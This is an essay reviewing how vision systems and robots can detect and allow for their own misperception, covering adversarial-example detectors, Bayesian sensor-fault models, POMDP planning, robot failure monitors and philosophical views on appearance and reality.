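The search must succeed, because the original picture is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any other picture found is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be correct too. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

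For a real network, the search would take far too much computation. Tramèr argues that the result is still relevant to detectors that people can run, because nobody has found a way to turn extra computation alone into robustness, and the main constraint seems to be data. His construction needs no more training data than the detector, so a claim of very robust detection deserves as much suspicion as a claim of very robust classification.

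For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with the same accuracy at 4/255. The best result then known without extra data was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.71% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A detector with a much higher reported robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a new record in classification. Conversely, Tramèr shows that a robust classifier can be turned into a detector that is robust at twice the limit. But the detector rejects any unaltered picture on which the classifier isn't robust, so one built from the RobustBench classifier might answer only about 74% of ordinary pictures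 correctly.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, June 2026) describes a detector that shows why the kind of attacker still matters. The detector combines a network that recognises types of attack with a test of stability. It makes ten copies of a picture, changes them with flips, blur, compression and similar operations, and measures how much the classifier's outputs and internal representations vary. A final network uses these measurements to estimate whether the picture is adversarial and how uncertain that estimate is.

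On small ImageNet pictures, AEGIS had an average AUROC of 91.8% across five kinds of attack. This fell to 86.5% for a combination of attacks that wasn't used in its training. Its attack detector also wrongly rejected 3.8% of unaltered pictures, which would be about one frame a second for a camera that records 30 frames a second.

These results don't contradict Tramèr, because AUROC measures how well a detector separates a given collection of pictures, while robust accuracy requires that no allowed alteration succeeds. They also don't answer Carlini and Wagner. The attackers had full knowledge of the classifier, but Boughdiri and colleagues report no attack designed to evade the detector as well, and they list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks. An attacker trying to evade both would look for alterations that keep the same wrong answer through flips and blur. Crawford and colleagues'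 experiments suggest that ordinary attacks already produce many of these, since flips and similar changes rarely restored the original answer.

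## Building a system that allows for its own misperception

A classifier that gives 80% to "dog" and 20% to "cat" is uncertain about the animal, but both probabilities depend on the camera working. A system that allows for its own misperception also accounts for the possibility that the image misrepresents the scene. It keeps beliefs about both the world and its sensor, and each new image can change both.

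### A belief about the camera

Suppose there is a 2% chance of an obstacle ahead of a car. A working camera makes a mistake in 1% of frames, whether or not there is an obstacle. There is also a 5% chance that glare has blinded the camera throughout, in which case it reports "clear" whatever is ahead. The camera now reports "clear" for ten frames in a row.

There are four possible situations. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each by the chance that it would produce ten "clear" reports.

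| Situation | Initial probability | Chance of ten "clear" reports | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, camera works | 0.019 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| No obstacle, camera works | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.842 |
| Obstacle, camera blind | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| No obstacle, camera blind | 0.049 | 1 | 0.049 |

The products add up to 0.892, and the two rows with an obstacle account for 0.001 of that, so the probability of an obstacle is about 0.11%. A system that ignored the possibility of a blind camera would put it at about 2 in 10²². Including that possibility matters more than the exact 5% figure. Even if the chance of blindness were one in a million, the probability of an obstacle would be about 2 in 100 million, still 14 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate that ignores blindness.

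Looking again with the same camera barely helps. The probability of an obstacle is 0.12% after one "clear" frame and 0.11% after ten. If the camera's errors are independent from frame to frame, the probability then rises to 0.26% after 100 "clear" frames and almost 2% after 1,000. A working camera would have raised about ten false alarms in 1,000 frames, so the absence of any is strong evidence that the camera is blind. The probability of an obstacle therefore returns to about what it was before the first frame, because a blind camera provides no information about the road.

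A different sensor can remove the doubt. Suppose a radar also errs 1% of the time, independently of the camera. If it reports "clear" after the camera's ten "clear" frames, the probability of an obstacle falls from 0.11% to about 0.001%. If it reports an obstacle, the probability rises to 10%, and the probability that the camera is blind rises from 5.6% to 15%. If the system did not allow for a blind camera, the radar's warning would raise the probability of an obstacle to only about 2 in 10²⁰, and the car would drive on.

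### Planning with an unreliable view

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is hidden. It lists the possible states and actions, how each action changes the state, the reward for each action in each state, and how likely each observation is. The system can't see the state, so it keeps a *belief*, which gives every state a probability. After an action a and an observation z, the belief in a state s′ becomes

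b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the old belief in state s, T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation in s′. The sum runs over all states s, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A state can include the condition of the camera as well as the road, so "obstacle, camera blind" is one possible state.

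The aim is to find a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action for each belief, with the highest expected total reward. Checking can increase that total, despite its own penalty, because a better belief leads to better actions later. Suppose that hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 1,000 units, braking carries a penalty of 1 and prevents the collision, and consulting the radar carries a penalty of 0.1. After the ten "clear" frames, driving on has an expected penalty of 1.12, and braking has a penalty of 1. Consulting the radar first, then braking only if it reports an obstacle, has an expected penalty of 0.12. A system that ignored the possibility of a blind camera would skip the check.

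The difficulty with camera images is O, because nobody can specify the probability of every possible image in every state. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, use an image classifier instead. The classifier gives f(s′ | image), the probability of a state given the image, and Bayes' rule reverses it. If every state counts as equally likely beforehand, the unknown terms cancel:

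b′(s′) ∝ f(s′ | image) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Under their assumptions, a perfect classifier would produce the same beliefs as the full model. Real classifiers make mistakes, so Schäfers and colleagues tried two ways of discounting an uncertain percept. Both start from an uncertainty score u, usually estimated by dropout sampling. The *threshold* method ignores the classifier when u is above a limit, normally 0.1, and treats all states as equally compatible with the image. The *weighting* method mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal ones:

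u × equal probabilities + (1 − u) × classifier's probabilities

It ignores the classifier completely once u reaches 0.5.

Suppose the system expects a traffic light to be red with 80% probability and green with 20%. The classifier then gives 90% to "green", with an uncertainty of 0.4. If the system ignores that uncertainty, its belief in green rises to 69%. The threshold method leaves it at 20%, and the weighting method raises it to 42%.

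The team tested these methods in simulated tasks. In one, a car may cross a junction only when the light is green and no ambulance is coming. In another, photographs of flowers reveal the agent's position on a grid, and the agent has to pick one kind of flower and avoid the poisonous ones. In a third, the agent crosses a frozen lake, knowing how slippery the ice is but having to work out its position from an overhead picture.

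| Method | Junction | Flower grid | Frozen lake, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, no discounting | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.31 |
| Beliefs, threshold | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.31 |
| Beliefs, weighting | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.31 |
| Current image only | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.31 |
| Perfect perception | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.31 |
| No images | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.23 |

Keeping a belief helped most in the flower grid, where the classifier was least accurate, because the agent could use earlier images and knowledge of its own moves to correct a misread flower. On clean images, discounting did not clearly help and sometimes lowered the score.

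Schäfers and colleagues then covered some of the images with random black and white dots. In the flower grid and the frozen lake, all three belief methods did better than ignoring the images, except when almost every image was noisy. Discounting helped at the junction when noise was common. In the flower grid, strict thresholds made things worse, probably because a classification split between a few flowers still rules out many others. The weighting method did well in both and needed no tuning.

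All three methods lost more at the junction than elsewhere, because the classifier there was often confidently wrong about noisy images, and an uncertainty score can't flag such errors. The discounting also works one image at a time, so if a blind camera produced ten confident "clear" percepts, the system would count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. Adding the camera's condition to the hidden state would address this, but the designers would also have to specify what a blind camera's images look like.

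### Moving to get a second view

*Active perception* means acting to get better evidence, for example by turning a camera, moving to one side or switching on a light. Another look is useful only if its result depends on which hypothesis is true. In the obstacle example, another frame from a blind camera would be "clear" with or without an obstacle, so the system can't use it to find out whether one is there.

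The car could test the same camera on something its map shows should be in view, such as a lane marking. Suppose a working camera finds the marking 95% of the time and a blind one never does. After the ten "clear" frames, failing to find the marking would raise the probability of blindness from 5.6% to 54%. Finding it would rule out complete blindness, although glare might still hide an obstacle elsewhere in the picture.

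Sideways movement can reveal distance. When a camera moves a distance b to the side, a point at distance Z shifts in the image by

shift = f × b / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a move of half a metre, a point 50 metres down an open road shifts by 10 pixels. If the road is only a painting on a wall 20 metres away, the same point shifts by 25 pixels. Dirt on the lens gives itself away too, because it stays in the same place in the picture when the camera turns.

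Moving to get a second view takes time and may not be safe. The second view also helps little if the cause of the error moves with the camera, as when a car is driving through a dust cloud or the same network misreads an object from both sides.

Meanwhile, the system still has to do something. Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, studied this problem with data from a drone that estimates the heading of a ground vehicle. Their system acts fully on an estimate only if the vehicle looks large enough in the picture and recent estimates have been steady. Otherwise, it can repeat its last command or move cautiously towards the new estimate:

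new command = (1 − α) × last command + α × new estimate

Suppose the drone's last command was 10 degrees, the estimate is now 40 degrees, and α is 0.2. The cautious rule moves the command only to 16 degrees in the first doubtful frame, which limits the effect of a brief error. If the estimate stays at 40, the command reaches about 30 degrees after five doubtful frames, whereas repeating the last command would keep it at 10. Ahmari and colleagues found that repeated commands could become badly out of date when the system treated few of its estimates as reliable, and that cautious blending did substantially better.

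Their two checks would not catch every sensor fault. If the video froze on a large, nearby vehicle, it would pass both, because the vehicle would be big enough and the estimates perfectly steady.

### Networks that judge other networks

Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Sentience*, propose a design that separates what a system perceives from what it takes to be real. They aim to define sentience in terms of computations that engineers could build, but the design can be considered without deciding whether it would produce experiences. It has three main parts.

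- *Persistent signals.* A first network turns sensor data into percepts. These keep influencing the system even when other evidence contradicts them.
- *A Reality Model.* The system keeps a separate representation of the state of the world and updates it according to how reliable the percept and the existing model each seem.
- *Second-order networks.* Each of these reads the activity of one layer of the first network and estimates the probability that what the layer represents is true. The rest of the system receives this number as an *epistemic tag* attached to the percept.

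For the Müller-Lyer figure, the first network would keep representing the lines as unequal, the Reality Model would represent them as equal, and the tag would mark the percept as mistaken. Demin and colleagues see advantages in keeping the mistaken percept, though deleting it would be simpler. For example, an agent that can't tell red from brown can predict its own mistakes if it knows which things look alike to it.

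The second-order networks have to learn which percepts are wrong. Demin and colleagues suggest comparing a percept with input from another sense, or checking that it changes as it should when the agent moves. They also suggest averaging noisy percepts over time, which would expose random errors but not a mistake the first network makes in every frame.

When no such check is available, a second-order network could predict the next percept and lower the tag if the prediction is far off. This might catch a hallucination that flickers in and out. It would probably fail to catch a blind camera that always reports "clear", because a constant signal is easy to predict.

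Demin and colleagues call the design a sketch and report no experiments, so we can't tell from their work how often the tags would be right.

### Finding the input at fault

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested a way of judging each input separately. A *vision-language-action model* is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Theirs controlled a simulated robot arm, with one camera overlooking the workspace and another on the wrist.

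They added a small calculation, called a head, to each input. A head compares the model's representation of the current input with those from its training and gives a number between 0 and 1. With a single training example at distance d, the number would be roughly

u = 1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. It is 0 for the training example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance. The heads require no further training of the robot's model. Other heads, which read the whole model at once, were about as useful as disagreement within an ensemble of two models and up to about 50 times faster to run.

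The table shows how well the heads detected several faults, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the range for the two whole-model heads.

| Fault | Wrist-camera head | Position head | Whole-model heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist image black from the start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Wrist image frozen for 60 steps | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Reported arm position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50–0.62 |

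When the wrist image was black, the wrist head detected the fault and the heads for the other inputs stayed at chance, so an operator would know which camera to check. The wrist head missed the frozen image, presumably because each frame still looked like an ordinary view. The whole-model heads did somewhat better because they could respond to unfamiliar combinations of inputs. They also detected an instruction that named objects missing from the scene, although the instruction and the scene were each familiar.

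Unfamiliar inputs aren't always harmful. Mild noise raised the wrist head's score without lowering the robot's success rate, while a black wrist image lowered that rate to zero. Keller and colleagues therefore warn that the heads measure how well the training covers an input, not whether the robot will fail.

### Monitors for robots

A *failure monitor* watches a robot throughout its attempt at a task. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines it as a function that turns the observations and actions so far into a single score for how far the attempt departs from a successful one. The monitor raises an alarm when the score first passes a threshold. A good monitor rarely raises an alarm during successful attempts and does so early in failed ones. Misperception is only one cause of failure, since a robot can drop a bowl that it saw correctly.

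Monitors can look for different signs of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes STAC, which checks whether a robot's actions stay consistent over time. It detected 99% of failures in which the robot behaved erratically. A robot can also fail by consistently doing the wrong thing, so a vision-language model checked video of the attempt for lack of progress. Sentinel, which combines the two monitors, detected every failure but raised the false-alarm rate to 13%.

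In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) instead monitor activity inside the robot's network. Their method, MIND, splits this activity into features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper about to close". MIND raises an alarm based on which features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off.

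| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Robots with diffusion policies | 100% | 13% |
| MIND | Four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% |
| Same network, all activity | Same four tasks | 95% | 6% |
| MIND, best variant | Real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 13% |

The real-robot result is much less certain than the simulated ones. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the monitor had little time to observe the failure. The main versions of the monitor did not reliably do better than chance on the real robot.

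MIND can sometimes separate a misperception from a bad decision. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. If "about to close" is active while "near bowl" is not, the decision was at fault. But when a language model diagnosed failures from a record of these activations, it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for one simulated robot.

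### When an alarm is worth acting on

A monitor can detect most failures and still not be useful, as *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) shows with simulated robot arms. One of its monitors raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. It detected 87.9% of failures and raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful attempts, but stopping and restarting at every alarm was worse overall than never intervening.

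Out of 1,000 attempts, about 137 would fail, and the monitor would stop 121 of them. It typically stopped them late, so each stop would save the equivalent of only about 9% of a reset, or 11 resets in total. The monitor would also stop about 63 attempts that were going to succeed. The robot would have to start each of these again, which would use the equivalent of about 1.24 resets per attempt, or 78 in total.

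This monitor would have been worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate had been below about 1%. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would stop being worthwhile if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts. These limits depend on the assumption that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth as much as a reset. Every failure in the tests was a robot running out of time, and an early stop would be worth far more if a failure could injure someone.

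The responses available to the system also matter. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues returned the simulator to saved moments in 66 failed attempts and tried alternatives. In 14 of the attempts, continuing from at least one saved moment had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, let go if necessary and backed away, raised the number of such attempts to 34.

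The tests of MIND also showed a flaw in a common way of scoring monitors. All the failed attempts lasted the full 220 steps, so merely counting steps gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000. Scoring only the early part of each attempt lowered the progress monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. MIND seems to do more than measure time, since it typically raised an alarm 10 to 28 steps after a failure began, compared with 49 to 158 for a rule based on the length of the attempt.

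### The monitor can be wrong too

A monitor is also fallible, so it seems to need its own monitor, and so on without end. This regress objection is right that no number of monitors can guarantee a true percept. On the real robot, MIND's features for holding a lid sometimes became active when the hand had never grasped the lid. A monitor that relies on those features can repeat the network's mistake.

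The usual reply to this regress is that a fallible monitor is still useful if its errors are sufficiently independent of the first model's. If the model is wrong 5% of the time and the monitor catches 90% of its errors, only 0.5% of percepts are undetected errors. A monitor that caught 60% would reduce them to 2%. Designers can stop adding monitors when the remaining risk is acceptable or another monitor would not reduce it enough to be worth adding.

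Extra monitors, like extra sensors, can't catch errors from a cause that defeats them all, and each one adds its own false alarms. If each monitor raises a false alarm on 3% of correct percepts, three independent monitors will raise at least one on about 9% of them.

Even if two systems make independent errors in ordinary use, an attacker can search for an input that fools both, as Carlini and Wagner did to defeat detectors of adversarial examples.

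The list of possible faults can be incomplete too. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero, so a system with no hypothesis for a frozen image can't conclude that the image is frozen, however many identical frames arrive. Its designers can add a general hypothesis that something else is wrong with the camera, but they then have to decide what images such a camera would produce.

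## Does a system that models its errors grasp that it could be wrong?

The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted machines to propose explanations that their designers had not listed in advance. In *Challenges to Machine Learning* (2007), he complained that machine learning looks for relations among observations, or appearances, and ignores the reality that produces them. He argued that science goes further, as when chemists inferred that atoms exist long before anyone had any idea how big they were.

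### The reality behind the readings

McCarthy's simplest example, in *Roofs and Boxes* (1998), is a billiard ball that rolls without friction around a rectangular arena. It bounces off the walls and some boxes, and passes under some roofs, which hide it from above but don't affect its path. Once a second, a device overhead records 1 if the ball is visible and 0 if it isn't. A program receives only these ones and zeroes and has to predict how the string continues.

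Suppose the ball rolls back and forth between a wall and a box 10 metres away, at 1 metre a second. A roof hides it when it is 6, 7 or 8 metres from the wall. The string repeats eleven ones, three zeroes, three ones and three zeroes, and a program could predict it from the repetition alone. If someone moves the box 1 metre closer to the wall, the three ones between the zeroes become a single one. A program that has worked out where the roof is can calculate this from the box's new position, but one that has learned only the old pattern has to learn the new one by observing it.

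McCarthy thought a program that knew about roofs and boxes could locate them, given enough data and computation. He thought inventing these ideas would be much harder, and compared it to scientific discovery.

McCarthy proposed a puzzle in 1999 with the same aim. The solver sees a flat display and has to work out the three-dimensional mechanism behind it. According to his *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI* (1999), he published the puzzle only on the web because it needed an interactive program. Grossman's *The elephant in the dark* (2006) describes a talk he gave about the puzzle in London, after which the audience discussed how to build the mechanism. Grossman pictured cardboard circles and couldn't see how to make the hidden arcs stop after one step, while others pictured Meccano, a construction toy, and saw no difficulty.

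Stephen Muggleton and Ramon Otero took up the puzzle in a short paper of 2006, *On McCarthy's appearance and reality problem*, for a conference on inductive logic programming. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define this field as a form of machine learning that finds a set of logical rules that generalises the training examples. It suits McCarthy's problem because the rules can mention things that nobody has observed. For the billiard ball, one rule might be

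the reading at time t is 0 if the ball is at place p at time t and a roof covers p

Grossman writes that McCarthy described "a bit of recent progress" with Muggleton and Otero, which suggests that they had not fully solved the puzzle. If people supply the concept of a roof, a program only has to find the roofs. McCarthy considered such help legitimate. He thought it best to give computers common-sense concepts, such as the idea that an object continues to exist when hidden, which he believed babies and dogs have from birth.

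Even with the right concepts, a program may find several realities that fit the same readings. McCarthy expected this ambiguity to shrink as readings accumulate. He compared it to a simple cipher in which each letter stands for another, where a message usually has several solutions if it is shorter than 21 letters but only one if it is longer. But more data of the same kind can't remove the ambiguity of scale. A camera that moves through a perfect half-size model of a town at half the speed records the same film as one in the real town.

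McCarthy's complaint applies less clearly to current networks. Zou and Marttinen's probe showed that a network can encode which of two objects is nearer, although a photograph doesn't record distance directly. But a network can do this without representing that its estimate may be wrong. McCarthy (2006) argued in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* that a robot needs to represent a dog, the appearance of a dog and the relation between them, because what looks like a dog may be a hologram, and a robot without that distinction would always believe what it sees.

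### Davidson on surprise

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that a creature can't have beliefs at all unless it understands that beliefs can be false. In his essay "Rational Animals", he imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding none. A loud bang could startle him even if he had no beliefs about it. The missing coin surprises him because he notices that he was wrong. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

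1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised to find that one of them is false.
2. To be surprised in this way is to notice that what one believed was false.
3. Noticing this requires the concept of a belief, as something that can be true or false.
4. So anyone who has beliefs has the concept of belief.

Davidson added that this concept requires language, because we learn what a mistake is by comparing our responses with those of others. Murphy's *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates the idea with two monkeys. If one reacts to a lion in poor light as if it were a gazelle, the other has an example of a mistake in front of it. A lone monkey could make the same error and suffer for it but, in Davidson's view, could never think of it as an error.

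Critics reply that animals and infants notice errors without language. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if they saw only one toy than if they saw two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes. The story of the two monkeys also has a problem, because a monkey can learn from the other's reaction only if it already treats that reaction as part of a world outside its own view, so the comparison can't be the source of that idea.

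How much Wynn's result counts against Davidson depends on what the long looks mean. They may show that the infants noticed a false belief, or only that a prediction failed. Machines can certainly register failed predictions. The standard measure is

surprise = −log₂ P(reading)

where P is the probability that the system gave to the reading beforehand. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses scores 20 bits, yet it doesn't show that anyone's belief about the coin was false. A system that only calculates this number is therefore not surprised in Davidson's sense. It would come closer if it had concluded that a door was locked, saw someone walk through it, and then withdrew both the conclusion and the detour that it had planned because of it.

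Critics also question what "the concept of belief" means. If it means attributing false beliefs to other people, children typically don't pass the standard tests until about four, yet a two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" plainly has a belief. Some experiments suggest that infants pass simpler tests much earlier, but if they do, the concept doesn't require language. If the concept is only an understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be, Davidson's argument is about the distinction that McCarthy wanted robots to make.

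The argument usefully distinguishes a failed prediction from a belief found to be false, but it is less convincing as an account of what it takes to have any beliefs. McCarthy was willing to say that a simple thermostat can believe the room is too hot or too cold, although it doesn't know that it is a thermostat. He used the word "believe" because it helps engineers design systems and find their errors, and the thermostat doesn't need a concept of belief for that.

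### Haugeland on perceiving objects

The philosopher John Haugeland asked what it takes to perceive an object. In a passage from his essay "Objective Perception", quoted by Adams and Maher in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, he distinguishes recognition, which can be wrong, from response: "a response is just whatever response it is to whatever is there". When shower steam sets off a smoke alarm, the device has responded to droplets in the air. This counts as a false alarm only because people installed the device to warn of fires.

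Haugeland's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To perceive an object, a perceiver must be able to get that object wrong.
2. A percept can be wrong only by some standard for what such an object can be or do.
3. The perceiver must hold its own percepts to that standard, which means rejecting those that show something impossible and looking for the mistake.
4. So a system that merely responds to its input, however reliably, doesn't perceive objects.

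A chess robot can catch some of its camera's errors by checking what it sees against the rules. Suppose the camera reports that a bishop has moved from a dark square to a light one. Bishops move only diagonally, so they stay on squares of one colour, and the program would reject the report and look again. If the camera makes this error in 1% of looks and opponents make such an illegal move in 0.1% of turns, a misreading is at first ten times as likely as an illegal move. If a second look gives the same result, and the camera's errors are independent, an illegal move becomes ten times as likely as two misreadings. The program can then attribute the conflict to the opponent rather than the camera.

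This check rejects impossible results and looks for a mistake, so it seems to do what Haugeland asks. A defender of Haugeland could object that the standard belongs to the programmers, as with the smoke alarm. But a standard can come from someone else and still become one's own, as when people learn the rules of chess.

A better objection is that when the standard itself seems to fail, the program can't check it unless its designers included that possibility. If bishops changed colour in every game, a person would eventually ask whether the players were using different rules, while the program would keep reporting illegal moves. So the check meets Haugeland's demand only in part, although engineers could extend it by having the program test other sets of rules.

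The philosopher Tyler Burge set a lower standard for perception. As someone walks around a square table, its image on the eye changes shape, but the person keeps seeing a square. Automatic processes called *constancy mechanisms* do this by ignoring unlikely causes, such as a table that keeps changing shape. Burge held that these mechanisms are enough for perception to represent the world, without any reasoning by the perceiver. A network that correctly reports the table's shape from every angle does something similar, although Burge also required the mechanism to have an evolved function.

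Adams and Maher use Haugeland's work to argue against Burge. They say that if a simple sensory response doesn't represent anything, neither does a constancy mechanism, because the two differ too little. They conclude that such mechanisms represent things only in a borrowed sense. By this reasoning, the network wouldn't perceive the table, however accurate it was.

Haugeland's standard may exclude most animals. A dog that misjudges the flight of a ball can change direction and catch it, and it is natural to say that the dog saw the ball. But it is far from clear that the dog holds its percepts to any standard for what balls can do. It seems more reasonable to treat Haugeland's standard as describing a more demanding kind of perception than to say that the dog only responds to the ball without seeing it.

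### Cantwell Smith on judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, thinks AI lacks *judgment*, by which he means the open-minded deliberation we expect from responsible adults. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he contrasts it with *reckoning*, the manipulation of representations, which he thinks is all computers do. If he seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect he had blinked or someone had jostled the desk, and he would try to find out.

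His argument is as follows:

1. Judgment has to be about the world itself, not only about the representations that a system receives.
2. This requires a system to distinguish appearance from reality, and to defer to reality when the two conflict.
3. A system defers to reality only if something is at stake for it, so that it cares whether it is right. Smith borrows Haugeland's phrase that it must "give a damn".
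4. Reckoning systems have no such stakes.
5. So they don't have judgment.

A system with an accurate model of its errors would also reject the leaping cup. Cups almost never leap and camera errors are common, so by Bayes' rule an error is the more likely explanation. Smith also wants a system to question the categories it uses to describe the world, and to care about the answer.

Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, as described in a London Review of Books review, uses Georgian Bay in Ontario to illustrate the problem with categories. A map of the bay shows a definite number of islands. An aerial photograph also shows the rock under the water, which makes it hard to say where one island ends or how many there are. A system could give a 60% probability to "seven islands" and 40% to "eight", but no measurement would show which is right until someone decides what counts as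 an island. The reviewer concludes that people cope with such problems because they understand that their ideas are imperfect.

An error model over a fixed list of categories can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to improve the list. Engineers could test this part of Smith's demand by checking whether a system detects that its categories no longer fit and proposes better ones.

Caring is much harder to test for. A planning program may receive a penalty of 1,000 units for a collision, but Smith is unlikely to count a number as a stake. If he accepts some behaviour as evidence of caring, engineers can try to build a system that behaves that way. If he accepts none, it is unclear how he knows that other people care. He could reasonably answer that we judge people by their behaviour and what we know about its causes, and that other people are built as we are. But then the same behaviour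 would be weaker evidence of caring in anything built differently, whether or not it cares.

Critics also object that people often fall short of Smith's standard, which he treats as an ideal. A tired driver, for example, may not question what they see at all. Deciding whether a person or a machine should do a job requires knowing how often each makes mistakes and how bad those mistakes are, not only which is capable of judgment.

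### The functionalist reply

*Functionalism* identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. A functionalist can therefore ask what people use the distinction between appearance and reality to do, and whether a machine could do the same things.

Suppose a delivery robot mistakes a mirror for an open doorway. Its ultrasonic sensor, which times echoes of sound, detects a solid surface. The robot lowers its confidence in the doorway and moves sideways for a better view. It sees what looks like another robot moving in the same way and concludes that it is facing a mirror. It removes the doorway from its map and cancels the route through it. It records that the mirror looks like a doorway from that side, predicts that other robots will make the same mistake, and warns them. Suppose it can also do this with unfamiliar kinds of deception, and sometimes finds that its categories are at fault.

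Such a robot gives less weight to doubtful percepts, seeks better evidence and revises whatever depended on the mistake. It keeps track of both how things look and how they are. According to the functionalist, that is what it means to grasp that one could be wrong, and the critic has to say what is missing. The critic can't point to the lack of a guarantee that the robot's corrections are right, because people have no such guarantee either and demanding one would restart the regress of monitors.

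One objection is that the robot's internal state means "mirror" only to its programmers. The functionalist can reply that the state's meaning comes from its role rather than its name. If the programmers renamed it "A17" throughout the program, the robot would still enter that state in front of mirrors, avoid the false doorway and warn the others.

Burge raises a different problem, which Adams and Maher summarise. A sensory system can do its job without being accurate, because a fast, inaccurate one may keep an animal alive better than a slow, accurate one. A car that brakes for every shadow might be useful if needless braking did little harm, but most of its percepts would be false. Useful behaviour is therefore not enough, and the functionalist has to include error correction in the functional role, as the mirror example does.

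Existing systems fill parts of this role. Schäfers and colleagues' agents discounted uncertain percepts, and Keller and colleagues' heads could show which of a robot's inputs was unfamiliar. Demin and colleagues have only proposed their second-order networks, which would attach an estimate of truth to each percept. None of these systems could identify the cause of a fault that its designers had never considered, so even a functionalist should say they only partly grasp their own fallibility.

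### Correcting a belief without correcting the percept

The robot removed the false doorway from its map, but people often still see an illusion after learning that it is false. The Müller-Lyer lines, for example, still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used such cases to argue that much of early vision is *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that what a person knows or wants doesn't change its output. Psychologists agree that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists, but they still dispute how far Pylyshyn's claim is true.

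This shows that a person can correct a belief without changing the percept. A machine can therefore defer to reality in Smith's sense even if its first network keeps misreading the picture, as long as the rest of the system stops relying on the misreading.

Engineers could retrain a network until it correctly reports the lines as equal. But the network might still have no way to represent that the lines look unequal to others or that it once misjudged them. A lower error rate is therefore not evidence that a system understands its errors.

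An error's persistence isn't evidence of understanding either. LLaVA turns a picture into visual tokens before the question has any effect, so telling the model the truth can't change those tokens. Similarly, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high keeps doing so after its owner finds out. The owner shows that they understand the error by subtracting two degrees. A test of understanding should therefore look for a system that keeps the false appearance, represents the truth separately and uses each where it is needed.

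Watanabe's models gave different answers about how lines look and how they are, but they may only have learned how people talk about illusions. The evidence would be stronger if a system acted on the difference. For example, a robot with a ruler might reach for the longer line while predicting that another robot with the same camera but no ruler would reach for the shorter one.

### Observations that would separate the views

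Several experiments could test what these philosophers disagree about. Their results would be informative only if the model's training data contained nothing like the test, because a model that has read about surprise can describe it convincingly.

| Test | Result that would count as success | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Give a program the ones and zeroes from a roofs-and-boxes arena, without naming roofs or boxes, then move a box | It predicts the new string from the box's new position | McCarthy's claim that learning programs find only patterns in appearances |
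| Show a system two equally improbable events, only one of which contradicts something it had concluded | It withdraws the conclusion, and what depended on it, only after the contradiction | Davidson's distinction between surprise and a failed prediction |
| Show a chess robot games under slightly different rules | It first doubts its camera, then the players, and finally its own rules | Haugeland's demand that a perceiver hold percepts to a standard |
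| Reward a robot for reporting an empty shelf as full | It still checks the shelf and reports the truth | Smith's demand that a system care about being right |
| Add a fault that nobody has described to it, such as a camera image that arrives two seconds late | It identifies the delay and allows for it | The functionalist's claim that a machine can play the whole role |

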